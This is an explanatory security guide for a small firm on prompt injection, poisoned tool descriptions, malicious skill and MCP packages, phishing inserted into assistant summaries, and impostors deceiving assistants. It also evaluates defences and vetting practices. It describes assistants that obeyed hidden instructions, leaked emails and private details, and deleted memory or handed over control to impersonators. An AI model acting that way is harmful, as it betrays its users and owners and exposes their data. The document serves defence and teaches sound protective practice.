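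Their server first described its tool only as returning a random fact of the day, and the user approved it. The second time the server started, it supplied a different description for the same tool. The new description contained instructions for the assistant to send WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and include the chat history it had read earlier. The next time the user asked the assistant to send a message, it followed those instructions.

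The user's approval didn't help because it applied to an earlier description of the tool. Some applications showed users a tool's description at the start but didn't notify them when it changed.

The applications asked the user to confirm each outgoing message, but the confirmation box was misleading. It identified the recipient only as a phone number, and the message seemed to contain only a short greeting. The stolen chats were in the same message, out of view far to the right, and Cursor, the programming application in the test, showed no scrollbar.

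The rogue server only supplied text, so running it in a sandbox would not have stopped the leak. The data left through the genuine WhatsApp tool, and the assistant never called the rogue one. An investigator who looked only at tool calls would find no sign of the rogue server, so the firm's logs should also include the tool descriptions loaded in each session.

The researchers also leaked the user's contacts without a rogue server, by sending the user a WhatsApp message that contained an injection, though this was slightly harder. They suggest that models may give tool descriptions more authority than tool results, which would make a poisoned description more dangerous than the same words in an email.

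A malicious tool description can also lie dormant. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes one that takes effect only when the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". Someone who tests the tool briefly before approving it could easily miss the attack.

Invariant Labs did not report a success rate, and its tests used software from early 2025. A firm should test its own application by changing the description of a harmless test tool and seeing whether the application asks for approval again.

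### What attackers have published

Many real attacks have used hostile code. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The server, postmark-mcp, was a package on npm, a public code registry, and let assistants send email through the mail service Postmark. Postmark had not published it. A developer had copied Postmark's code and released it under the same name. Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 were clean, but version 1.0.16 added one line that sent the developer a hidden copy of every email.

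The assistant had no way to notice the extra recipient. It requested an ordinary email, the package's code added the recipient, and the assistant then received confirmation that the email had been sent.

Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day were leaking from about 300 organisations. This was a guess based on 1,500 downloads a week and an assumption that a fifth of them were in active use. The Hacker News (2025) reported 1,643 downloads in total. It also reported that the developer first uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version two days later, on 17 September, whereas Koi warned that a tool can work properly for months before turning malicious.

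The largest documented case involves skills, which are folders of written instructions, often with programs, that an assistant loads to learn a task. In early 2026, Koi checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw assistant, and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from a single campaign. By 16 February, the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had counted 824 malicious ones. The malicious share had fallen from about 12 percent to under 8 percent.

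Most of these skills had professional-looking instructions to first install another program, which was supposedly required. That program was malware that stole passwords and other data. Attackers gave 29 of the skills names similar to that of the marketplace's own software. They presented another 17 as tools for connecting the assistant to Gmail and other Google office services, which might well have attracted a firm like this one.

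Broader surveys found much lower shares. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16 percent. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 among about 150,000 skills in seven registries, or 0.27 percent, but it reviewed only the 620 its scanner had flagged, so the true number could be higher. One attacker was behind more than half of the malicious activity in the first survey, and most of the 703 real examples in *MalSkillBench* (2026) came from a few large campaigns. An average share is therefore a poor guide to the firm's risk, which depends heavily on whether a campaign is under way in the marketplace it uses.

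ClawHub responded to the early reports by adding automated scanning. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five harmful skills there between February and May 2026. One padded a file with 22 megabytes of filler, because many scanners skip very large files. Another posed as a financial adviser and fetched its list of recommended products from the publisher's website each time. The publisher earned commission on these products and could change the list at any time. ClawHub deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them.

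Programming assistants remain a target. In November, *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported on an add-on in Cursor's marketplace that gathered information about the user's computer and tried to open a hidden connection into it.

### Keeping one tool from steering another

Shi and colleagues tested five existing defences against cross-tool poisoning, including a warning in the standing instructions and a filter that removed tools irrelevant to the task. None reduced the attack success rate enough, so they built a system called Tool-Guard.

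Tool-Guard leaves at least some tool descriptions visible because the model needs them to plan. Before a tool call runs, a language model checks whether the call fits the user's request and the steps so far. It also checks whether the values in the call come from the request or from an earlier tool result. Neither check uses the tool descriptions. If a call fails a check, Tool-Guard moves the requested tool to a second list and has the model plan the step twice, once with the descriptions on each list.

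In the banking example, the unexplained email would fail the checks and the email tool would move to the second list. The model would then consider that tool without seeing the backup tool's description, so it would have no reason to send the account details anywhere.

The team poisoned about 40 percent of the tools in AgentDojo's simulated tasks and measured the attack success rate, the share of the 97 tasks in which the attacker's action got through. With GPT-4o-mini, Tool-Guard cut this rate from 10 percent to zero. Under the strongest adaptive attack, which used another model to keep rewording the tool description, the rate was 15 percent without Tool-Guard and 2 percent with it. Tasks run with the defence used 1.45 times as many tokens and took 3.7 times as long, so a banking task went from 4 seconds to about 15. GPT-4o-mini resisted these attacks better than most of the models in the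 study, all of which are now old.

The checks did most of the blocking. Removing the two lists but keeping the checks left the attack success rate against GPT-4o at 2 percent, but reduced the share of normal tasks completed from 72 to 56 percent. Planning with separate lists mainly let the assistant continue legitimate work after a call failed.

The check on values has a gap because it accepts any value that an earlier tool returned. If the assistant calls a hostile tool, that tool could return the attacker's address, which could then pass the check. Shi and colleagues poisoned only the tools' descriptions, not the tools' code.

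### Checking each value

*Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a stricter check called AuthorityFlow. It first sets which sources may determine which values for the current request. If the office manager asks the assistant to pay the timber supplier, the account number might be allowed to come from the firm's supplier record but not from the text of an incoming email. AuthorityFlow then traces each important value in the proposed call to its source. It blocks the call unless the source supports the value and is allowed to determine it.

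The researchers ran 144 tasks with and without hostile content. They counted an attack as successful if an executed call contained the attacker's value. With the model Qwen3.6-27B, the attack success rate fell from 93 to 9 percent, and the share of tasks the assistant completed when there was no attack fell from 90 to 83 percent. CaMeL, an earlier system that strictly limits how data can flow between tools, let through fewer than 1 percent of attacks but completed only 44 percent of normal tasks.

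Blocking a false payment still leaves the correct one to be made. Under attack, the assistant with AuthorityFlow completed only 27 percent of the users' tasks. Adding a step that tried to repair the blocked values raised this to 58 percent.

In these tests, the attacker wrote emails, reviews and transaction notes but could not change the tools. AuthorityFlow reads the tools' descriptions when it sets its rules, so a poisoned description might corrupt the rules. The results are good evidence for checking account numbers and recipients, but they don't show that AuthorityFlow would have stopped the WhatsApp attack.

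### Comparing a description with the code

A firm can also look for a poisoned description before it installs the tool. Song, Dai and Tao (2026), in *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents*, had a language model summarise a tool's code without seeing the description, then compare its summary with the description. If a weather tool's description includes a request for access to the user's mail but nothing in the code uses mail, the comparison should flag the mismatch.

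The method classified 93.8 percent of 503 tools correctly. Because 377 of the tools were poisoned and only 126 were clean, a program that flagged every tool would have scored 75 percent. The method missed 3.5 percent of the poisoned tools and wrongly flagged 12.7 percent of the clean ones, so it would have scored about 92 percent on equal numbers of each.

Poisoned tools are probably much rarer in practice. If 10 tools in 1,000 were poisoned, a detector with the same error rates would catch nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about 125 clean ones. Only about one flagged tool in 14 would be poisoned, and accuracy would fall to about 87 percent. Approving every tool would be 99 percent accurate but catch none of the poisoned ones. The firm should therefore judge the detector by its misses and false alarms, and treat a flag as a reason to look more closely.

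The false alarm rate could be lower on real tools, because nearly all the false alarms Song and colleagues examined came from test tools whose code was a simplified version of the function described. Comparing code with descriptions still worked far better than reading descriptions alone. PromptArmor, which has a language model judge the description, missed 61 percent of the poisoned tools. A simpler detector that also uses a language model this way missed none but wrongly flagged 91 percent of the clean ones.

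The method needs the source code, which the firm can't see when a tool runs on the courier's own server. It also relies on the code being harmless, and checks the description for instructions that the code doesn't support. A tool like postmark-mcp, whose code does things that aren't in its description, could pass this check.

Tool-Guard and AuthorityFlow also left the tools' code unaltered in their tests, so none of the three results shows how well a defence would handle hostile code, which attackers have often used. The firm therefore still has to vet each tool.

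### Vetting a tool

The first step is to find out who publishes it. The office manager should follow the link on the courier's own website, since a marketplace search may turn up an impostor. A publisher's reputation is useful but limited evidence. For example, the developer of postmark-mcp used a real name and had a history of legitimate projects.

Next, the manager should compare the data and access the tool requests with its purpose. A parcel tracker needs a tracking number but has no obvious use for the firm's mail or a payment account. The manager should read the full description of every tool and parameter, and reject any add-on whose instructions involve pasting commands into a terminal or opening a password-protected download. If the code is available, someone with the right skills should read it and list the web addresses it contacts. Unit 42 recommends checking the publisher, reading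 the source files line by line and comparing the add-on's network traffic with its documentation. A firm of 40 people may have to pay someone to do these checks or use only tools from companies it already deals with.

A clean scan does not prove that a skill is safe. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, describes a dataset of 67,453 skill versions that OpenClaw and NVIDIA staff released to study cases in which scanners disagree about the same skill. Scanners can also all be wrong, as in a later campaign where a malicious skill passed three audits.

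Once the manager approves a tool, the firm should install that exact version and turn off automatic updates, which programmers call pinning. It should also keep a copy of the approved description. A firm that had pinned postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15 would not have received the malicious line of code.

Pinning covers only what the firm has installed. In June 2026, the security company AIR published a harmless-looking skill that got past well-known scanners and, by its own count, reached 26,000 assistants (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*). The skill linked to an outside page, which AIR changed after the review (Hoppe, 2026, *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*). The skill file itself didn't need to change. The manager should therefore refuse add-ons that fetch instructions from elsewhere. For a tool on the courier's server, the firm's software can compare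 the description with the approved copy at every connection and disable the tool if they differ, but it can't detect changes the courier makes to the code behind that description.

The firm should check every update against the version it approved for new instructions, parameters and addresses. A small change can matter a great deal, as the single added line in postmark-mcp did. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers cloned existing skills and later added code to steal login details. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads.

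Waiting before installing routine updates can help, because other people may find malicious code first. OSV's public malware record *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) appeared nine days after the malicious version of postmark-mcp, so a two-week delay would have been long enough. But the firm shouldn't delay security fixes. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026), a WhatsApp MCP server had a flaw before version 0.2.1 that let attackers send messages and steal files without logging in, so a firm that stayed on an older version for safety would have kept the flaw.

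### What a signature proves

A publisher signs a package by using a secret key to compute a value from its contents. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed those exact contents. This detects tampering, and it can expose an impostor if the firm already knows whose signature to expect. A signature from Postmark, for example, would have distinguished its own package from the copy.

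Verifying a signature doesn't test what the code does. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed version 1.0.16, and the signature would have been valid. Someone who steals a publisher's key can also produce valid signatures.

Attackers can even exploit a harmless signed program. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes fake skills that included the genuine updater for Notepad++, a text editor. When the updater ran, it loaded a malicious file that the attacker had placed in the same folder. The updater's signature was valid, so checking it would not have revealed the malicious file. On 26 November 2026, AIR counted 487 public code repositories that still contained the attacker's files.

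### Removing a tool

Before connecting a tool, the firm should know how to remove it. The developer of postmark-mcp deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but every installed copy kept running. The firm would have had to uninstall it, search its mail records for the hidden recipient, and change any passwords or keys that had passed through email.

Uninstalling a malicious add-on may not be enough if its code has already run. *MalSkillBench* describes a skill that, once used, made every later session download and run the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again. Unit 42 found other skills that set up scheduled tasks on the computer, which remained after the skills were removed. If the firm finds such code, it should disconnect the computer, reinstall it from a clean copy and change its passwords from a different machine. It should also check the assistant's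 settings and memory before reconnecting any tools.

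## Deceiving the user and impersonating the user

Several of the defences described so far depend on the office manager, who reads the assistant's reports, approves payments and rings suppliers. An attacker can use the assistant to deceive the manager, or deceive the assistant by posing as the manager, an administrator or a colleague.

### A phishing message inside a summary

In phishing, a criminal poses as an organisation the victim trusts in order to get a click, a password or a payment. *ChatGPhish*, which the security company Permiso published on 29 May 2026, describes how a web page could get ChatGPT to deliver a phishing message.

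Permiso's researchers added instructions near the end of an ordinary GitHub page describing a software project. They opened the page in Firefox and used a menu option that sends it to ChatGPT for a summary. ChatGPT summarised the project correctly, then added a notice that a new device had joined the user's account, with a link to click. The notice had the same formatting as the rest of the answer, and nothing showed that the link came from the page. The attack also worked on a page the researchers hosted themselves. Permiso doesn't consider this a flaw in Firefox, which only passed the text along.

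ChatGPT's website also loaded images from addresses that the page supplied, including a QR code. A user who scans a code with a phone loses the computer's protections, such as link previews, lists of blocked sites and a password manager that recognises the wrong address. Loading any image also sent the user's IP address and browser type to the attacker's server, and revealed when ChatGPT produced the answer. An attacker could use this to confirm that a particular target had read the page.

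Suppose the fit-out firm's manager asks for a summary of a flooring company's web page, and the summary ends with a warning about the firm's email account. The warning would look out of place on the page, because a flooring company has no reason to know about the firm's email, but the manager doesn't see that clue in the assistant's answer. The firm's mail filter can't catch the warning either, because it didn't arrive by email.

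Permiso didn't test users or give a success rate, so its research doesn't show how many people would click. OpenAI could not reproduce the first report, and it closed a revised one as a duplicate of an issue someone had already reported. Permiso's timeline doesn't include a fix.

### Links that fill in a request, and shared chats

Any link can open an assistant with a request already filled in, as the "Summarize with AI" buttons do. If the assistant's website submits the request automatically, one click sends it in the user's name. In January 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed such an attack, called Reprompt, on the consumer version of Microsoft's Copilot. The link led to Microsoft's genuine site, so a user who checked the address would have found nothing wrong.

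After the click, Copilot carried out the request in the link and then took further instructions from the attacker's server. The attacker could use these to request personal details or a summary of the files the user had opened that day. The attack could continue after the user closed the chat. Since the later instructions weren't in the link, inspecting it would not have revealed what the attacker wanted. Microsoft fixed the flaw before Varonis published its findings, and the business version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, did not have it.

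A filter that checks only emails, web pages and tool results would miss the request in the link, because the request arrives as the user's own message.

Attackers also exploit readers' trust through shared chats. Services such as ChatGPT let users publish a conversation at a public address on the service's own website. In December 2025, the security company Huntress traced a Mac infection to a shared ChatGPT conversation. The victim had searched the web for a way to free up disk space and opened the conversation, which ranked high in the results. It presented a command as a safe way to clean up the computer. The victim pasted the command into the Mac's Terminal program, and it installed software that steals passwords and other data. Huntress found a similar conversation on Grok.

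The website was genuine, but a stranger had steered the conversation and chosen to publish it. A reader can't tell what the stranger did to get the assistant's answer. Unlike Permiso and Varonis, Huntress was investigating a real infection, but one case is weak evidence of how common the attack is.

### Posing as the owner

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how twenty AI researchers tried to mislead and break six assistants over two weeks in early 2026. Each assistant had an owner who set it up and controlled it, but other people could also write to it by email or on the chat service Discord. The assistants ran on OpenClaw, four with the model Kimi K2.5 and two with Claude Opus 4.6.

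The assistants had far more access than a careful firm would allow. Each had its own email account, long-term memory and a virtual machine (a simulated computer) on which it could run any command. Each assistant could also rewrite its own standing instructions. The table lists some attempts by people other than the owner.

| Who the person seemed to be | What the person wanted | What the assistant did |
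|---|---|---|
| A stranger with no stated reason | To run commands and to list or move files | Two assistants complied with most requests |
| Someone with an urgent problem | A list of recent emails | Sent details of 124 emails, then the text of nine |
| A colleague working with the owner | The owner's private details | Refused to give a social security number, but sent the whole email containing it |
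| The owner, by display name, in the same channel | Privileged access | Noticed that the account was different and refused |
| The owner, by display name, in a new private channel | To delete its memory files and hand over control | Complied |
| An administrator, using false system tags | To switch off its safety rules | Refused more than 14 variations |
| The owner, locked out of all accounts | To stop obeying the owner's usual account | Two assistants refused |

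The false system tags failed because the assistant recognised them as ordinary text. Polite requests that looked harmless worked much better, even when they didn't benefit the owner. The assistant leaked the private details because it reacted to how the request sounded and didn't check the contents of the email it was about to send.

Discord lets anyone choose a display name, but each account also has a permanent ID. In the original channel, the assistant compared IDs and spotted the impostor. In the new channel, it had no record of its earlier suspicions and relied on the name and the tone of the messages. After the two weeks, one researcher used the same method to get an assistant to email a false accusation about a named person to everyone on its contact list. At the fit-out firm, a similar message could reach every client.

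Pressure also worked without impersonation. One assistant had named several researchers in a public post without their consent. One of them complained and rejected each remedy the assistant offered as too small. The assistant then deleted names from its memory and showed the researcher internal files. It also agreed to leave the server, and stayed only because its owner stepped in.

Shapira and colleagues write that the assistants complied with "most" requests from non-owners in one set of tests, but they don't give an exact share. They were looking for weaknesses rather than estimating a rate, and they did not record every failed attempt. Several researchers tried to impersonate the owner before one found the method that worked. Assistants with the same model also behaved differently. When a researcher asked both Claude assistants to move a file, one complied, while the other refused and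 later warned the first that the request looked like social engineering.

The results therefore show that these failures can happen with capable models, but not how often the firm should expect them. The firm's assistant can't run commands, so an impostor could do less damage with it, but it can still send quotes and contracts. A subcontractor might get a rival's prices just by telling it that the manager is away and the tender closes at five.

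### A click the user didn't make

Checking the user's account is not enough if other software can act in the user's place. In July 2026, Manifold Security reported that Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's assistant for the Chrome browser, did not check whether a click that started a task came from the user, so another browser extension with access to Claude's website could produce the click. The Hacker News (2026) examined the code and confirmed the finding.

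The attacker could start only nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's mail, documents or calendar. Anthropic had introduced this restriction in May after an earlier flaw. It was a real improvement, but as Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) explains, it limited which tasks outsiders could request without limiting who could request them.

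In the default mode, the user had to approve the task before the assistant read anything, but with the "Act without asking" setting on, the task ran without approval. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 with the setting on. The company had reported the flaw in May, and The Hacker News found no fix as of 14 July.

The attack worked with all three Claude models that users could choose, because the fault was in the extension. Even a model that could spot every lie would have received what looked like a genuine request. However, the attacker needed a malicious extension in the victim's browser, which makes the attack harder to carry out than one sent by email.

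### Treating the assistant like an employee who will be deceived

OpenAI argued in March 2026 that the most effective injections now resemble social engineering, so defenders should borrow from the way companies protect their staff. Classifiers often lack the facts they need to recognise a lie, and customer service staff have the same problem. Some people successfully lie to them to get refunds, so the company's software caps refunds and flags suspicious emails. Developers should likewise design assistants so that a successful deception does limited damage.

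OpenAI recommends asking what controls a person in the assistant's position would have and building those. In ChatGPT, for example, software checks whether the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to an outside party. If so, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of fail before this point because the model refuses, but gives no figures for the refusals or the check.

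The Decoder called OpenAI's earlier comparison of prompt injection with scams and social engineering misleading, and there is a good case for that view. An employee who believes a forged letter still knows it is a letter and not an order from the boss, whereas a model can mistake the text of an email for the user's own words. Better models or software might reduce this technical weakness more than anyone can expect to reduce human gullibility. But the weakness is another reason for the firm to limit the damage, so OpenAI's advice holds even if the comparison is imperfect.

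Many protections for staff, such as spending limits, a second signature on large payments and a rule to ring suppliers about new bank details, apply equally whether the person or the assistant was deceived. Some are easier to enforce on an assistant, because the software that controls its tools can refuse to proceed every time a step is skipped, while an employee can talk a colleague into skipping one.

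Other protections rely on memory of earlier requests, which an assistant may lack. An employee who gets three odd requests for money in one morning will probably become suspicious by the third, even if they come from different people. An assistant that handles each request in a new session may treat every one as the first, as the impostor on Discord found. A limit on each payment is therefore not enough. If the firm let its assistant pay up to £200 at a time without approval, twenty successful deceptions could cost £4,000. Limiting the total to £500 a day would cap the day's loss at that amount, however many deceptions worked.

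An attacker can also buy access to the model behind many assistants and reword a message until it works, whereas nobody can practise on a copy of a human employee. MemGhost used a similar method, training its email writer on a simulated assistant. One successful message may then work on every firm with a similar set-up. Defenders also benefit from the shared model, because an improvement to it reaches all those firms at once, while staff training has to reach each person.

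Employees can also check a story by walking over to the manager's desk or asking someone who was at the meeting. An assistant has only the channels the firm gives it, and the attacker may control one of them.

OpenAI expects that a sufficiently intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person, but says using one won't always be practical or affordable. Even such a model would need a reliable way to tell who is asking.

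### Confirming who is asking

In one test in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher emailed two assistants from an unfamiliar address, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both assistants rejected the claim and asked the owner's Discord account for confirmation. The account replied that it was genuine, and they took this as proof. They were right, but an impostor using the account would have given the same answer. The assistants also reassured each other, though both were relying on the same account.

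Confirmation has to come through a channel that the request doesn't put in doubt. Ringing a supplier on a known number to confirm new bank details meets this test. The fit-out firm should also require a call before the assistant sends confidential files to a new recipient or starts taking instructions from someone else.

A strict rule can also lock out the real user. The two assistants rejected every other proof the researcher offered, so an owner who really had lost both accounts could not have regained control through the assistants. The firm should decide in advance who can vouch for the manager, such as a director who can reset the account in person.

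For everyday requests, the firm's software should identify people by the account they signed in with, not by their display name. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the assistant's standing instructions so that it applies in every channel. This would have helped on Discord, but an ID from one service can't be used to identify someone on another. Having ordinary software compare the IDs before the message reaches the model is safer still, because the model can be persuaded to ignore a rule.

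These checks take time, and they can't detect someone using the manager's unlocked computer or an extension that forges clicks. None of the studies and disclosures above measured how many deceptions a phone call would have stopped. Calling the supplier back may help because the attacker would also have to control the supplier's phone.

### Showing where each part of an answer came from

In the ChatGPhish demonstration, a label on the link would have shown the user that it came from the GitHub page and not from OpenAI. The firm should choose an assistant that shows the source beside each claim and the full destination of each link. The software, rather than the model, has to add these labels, because an attacker can instruct the model to write false ones.

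Software can also block images from pages the assistant has read, which stops both the QR code and the signal to the attacker's server. Removing live links from summaries would add protection, but the manager would then have to open the original page to follow a useful link.

A source label doesn't prove that a claim is true, and a familiar name may make a false claim more convincing. If the claim comes from a stranger's comment on a timber supplier's website, the label should identify the comment as the source, not just name the supplier. Permiso did not test whether labels would change what users click, so firms shouldn't rely on them to protect payments or passwords.

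### Stopping requests that start themselves

A link may place text in the message box but should never submit it. The software should show the whole request, state that it came from a link and wait for the user to send it. This would have stopped Reprompt at its first step, which relied on Copilot running the request automatically. It protects less well against the memory-planting buttons, because a user who expects a summary may press send without reading to the end. The software can reduce this risk by blocking access to memory and private files for any request that came from a link, until the user separately allows that access.

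The same principle applies to forged clicks. Users of Claude for Chrome can turn off "Act without asking" and remove extensions that have access to Claude's website but don't need it. Turning the setting off restores the approval step but doesn't fix the flaw, and a tired or misled user may still approve a harmful action.

### Training the people who use it

Ordinary phishing training teaches people to look at the sender and the web address. Neither check helps when a warning appears in the assistant's own answer or a harmful command appears on ChatGPT's genuine site. The firm should therefore teach staff a few more specific habits:

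- If a summary contains a warning about an account, open that account from a saved bookmark and look for the warning there.
- Treat a shared chat as a web page written by a stranger.
- Never paste a command from a chat or a web page into a computer's terminal. Ask whoever looks after the firm's computers.
- Don't scan a QR code that appears in an assistant's answer.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI advises users to give specific instructions rather than broad ones, such as asking the assistant to review all their mail and do whatever it requires. A narrow request makes an unrelated action easier to notice. OpenAI also suggests keeping the assistant logged out of accounts that a task doesn't need, which protects the user's firm even when nobody notices the deception.

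It is unclear how much this training would help. Permiso and Varonis demonstrated their attacks without testing whether a warned user would behave differently, and *Agents of Chaos* tested attempts to deceive assistants, not office staff. The firm could measure the effect by placing a harmless false notice in a test page, asking staff to summarise the page, and counting how many follow the link before and after the training. With 40 people, only a large change would stand out from chance. A fall from 12 people clicking to 9, for example, would be little evidence that the training had worked.

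## Limiting what the assistant can reach and do

Scoping, which means limiting what the assistant can reach and do, comes first among the defences because it doesn't depend on anyone detecting the deception. For example, if the payment tool can only pay accounts on the firm's supplier list, a stranger's invoice goes unpaid even when both the assistant and the office manager believe it is genuine.

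A limit on what the assistant can do is reliable only if software outside the model enforces it. A standing instruction to pay only known suppliers is only text in the context window, and an attacker can try to talk the model out of following it. Models also tend to choose more powerful tools than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) reports a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 assistants chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30 percent of cases. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) proposes standing instructions and extra training to correct this. Both might prevent accidents, but a model that has begun to follow an attacker can ignore them.

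The aim is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs for its current job. Saltzer and Schroeder described the principle in 1975, but assistants often break it. According to *PRISM* (2026), mainstream software grants access once for a whole session and shows the model every tool on every connected server.

### Five kinds of limit

The broadest limit is on which accounts and folders the assistant can open. An assistant that signs in as the office manager can reach everything the manager can. Parkinson and colleagues describe a programming assistant that connects to GitHub with a broad access token, which works like a password. The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can open. Summarising the open issues in one project needs only two read-only tools. If the token only allowed the assistant to read that project,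 a hostile public issue could not lead it to publish private code from another. The fit-out firm should give its assistant a separate account that can open quotes and contracts but not the payroll.

The firm chooses which tools to load within those accounts, since the model can't use a tool that the software doesn't offer. It helps to split broad tools into narrower ones, such as separate tools for reading mail, saving a draft and sending a message.

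An attacker can do a lot of harm with a permitted tool, so the firm also needs to limit the values each tool accepts. For example, the email tool might accept only recipients in the firm's contacts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds a limit on what tools return. If a mail search strips out bank details before the model sees the results, the model can't leak them.

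Network limits apply to the computer the assistant runs on. In a sandbox, the assistant's programs can open only the files and internet addresses that the operator has allowed. The sandbox also restricts hostile code that acts without a tool call, as long as that code runs inside it.

Access can also expire. The software might give the assistant access to the contracts folder for one task, then remove that access. This suits occasional jobs better than recurring ones. If the assistant updates a calendar from the inbox every day, someone would have to keep renewing the permission.

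### Closing pairs on the grid

All 25 pairs on the firm's map are open when the assistant always has every tool, but most tasks need very few. The table shows four tasks, each starting with a fresh context window and without the assistant's saved notes.

| Task | Untrusted sources | Consequential action | Pairs open | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the day's mail | Outside email | None | 0 | The summary is false or repeats a phishing message |
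| Pay invoices | Outside email, shared files | Pay | 2 | A registered supplier gets the wrong amount |
| Tell a supplier when to expect payment | Outside email, shared files | Email outsiders | 2 | The reply reveals a rival's prices |
| Compare couriers | Web pages | Open any web address | 1 | A page biases the comparison |

For the mail summary, the software loads only a tool that reads mail. It must also block remote images in the answer. Otherwise, an outside email could again cause data to be sent to a web address, as in EchoLeak.

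Paying invoices leaves two pairs open, because the assistant has to read the invoice in the mail and the quote in the shared folder. Restricting payments to registered suppliers greatly reduces what an attacker can gain, though both pairs stay open. A stranger can no longer receive money but can still forge an invoice from the timber supplier, and the firm then has to ask the real supplier to return the payment. A dishonest supplier can still inflate a bill or send it twice.

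More limits on values would help here. If the firm has accepted a quote for £8,000 and already paid £5,000, the software could refuse any further payment above £3,000 on that job. It could also refuse any invoice number it has paid before. The accepted amounts should be kept in the same manager-only list as the suppliers' bank details, so that nobody can raise the limit by changing a shared file.

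Across all four tasks, only five different pairs are open, and never more than two at once. None of the tasks edits files or writes to memory, so an injection in one task can't leave anything in them for the next task. But the hostile email stays in the inbox, and the assistant may read it again.

### Progent

A general assistant also gets requests that nobody planned for, so researchers have built systems that write new limits for each request. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a checkpoint between the assistant and its tools. A language model reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes rules about which tools the assistant may call and with which values. Ordinary code checks each proposed call against these rules, blocks any call that no rule allows, and returns the reason to the assistant so it can try another way.

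The first rules may be too narrow, because the assistant often learns what a task requires only after starting it. The model can propose new rules after a tool returns a result. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, then checks whether the new rules allow any call that the old rules did not. The new rules need approval if they do, and otherwise take effect automatically. For example, changing "email any supplier" to "email the timber supplier" would take effect automatically, but adding a stranger's address would need approval.

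With GPT-4o on AgentDojo's simulated tasks, Progent cut the share of test cases in which attacks succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. The assistant completed about as many normal tasks as it did without Progent.

In these tests, the researchers automatically approved every proposed widening of the rules to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the low rates depended on the model seldom writing rules that helped the attacker. When the team kept the first set of rules without updating it, 2.5 percent of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. None succeeded when a person reviewed the rules, but the team assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness. Only 6 percent of updates needed approval.

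Three kinds of adaptive attack raised the success rate only slightly. The team left out two attacks that steered the assistant towards a different, legitimate hotel. Progent can't stop such attacks, because the user asked the assistant to book a hotel.

### ToolFence

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) focuses on attacks that use the right tool with the wrong value, such as a payment to a different account. An isolated model reads only the user's request and tool descriptions that the operator has checked. It writes permissions that specify the tool, the acceptable values or where they must come from, and how many times the assistant may use the tool. Code then checks every call against these permissions. If a task needs a permission that is missing, a second isolated model decides whether the request justifies it.

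The table gives results for the model Qwen3-max. "Tool filter" is a simpler defence that picks the tools for a task at the start and doesn't check values. CaMeL is the strict data-flow system that also failed many tasks in the AuthorityFlow tests. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attack succeeded.

| Defence | Normal tasks completed | Attack success, AgentDojo | Attack success, long attacks |
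|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 21% | 76% |
| Tool filter | 48% | 1.5% | 40% |
| CaMeL | 43% | 0% | 35% |
| ToolFence | 64% | 0% | 29% |

On AgentDojo, ToolFence lowered the task completion rate by only two percentage points. An assistant using ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as the undefended assistant, while one using CaMeL took almost 13 times as long.

ToolFence did much worse against the long attacks from the AgentLAB benchmark. These attacks spread an instruction over several emails, files and calendar entries, so that the harmful step looks necessary for the job. The second model could then approve an overly broad permission.

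Checking values accounted for much of the protection. On Llama 3.3 70B, removing those checks raised the attack success rate on ASB from 5 to 24 percent. In a separate banking test, permissions that named only the tool let through 89 percent of unauthorised calls. Adding checks on the source of each value, the stage of the task and the number of uses reduced this to 6 percent without blocking any legitimate calls. The researchers had added many calls designed to violate the stage and usage limits, so the size of the improvement partly reflects their choice of tests. All the remaining failures came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a new landlord.

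### Who writes the rules

The firm can write its own rules for four routine tasks and won't need to change them often. Writing and updating rules gets harder as the number of tools grows, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that people make mistakes when they write such rules by hand.

Models also make mistakes when they translate written policies into code. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a model working in a single pass got the code wrong for 62.5 percent of the policies that were supposed to forbid something. Some of the faulty rules passed automatic checks but blocked nothing. The firm should therefore test each rule with a call the rule should block, such as a £1 payment to an unregistered account.

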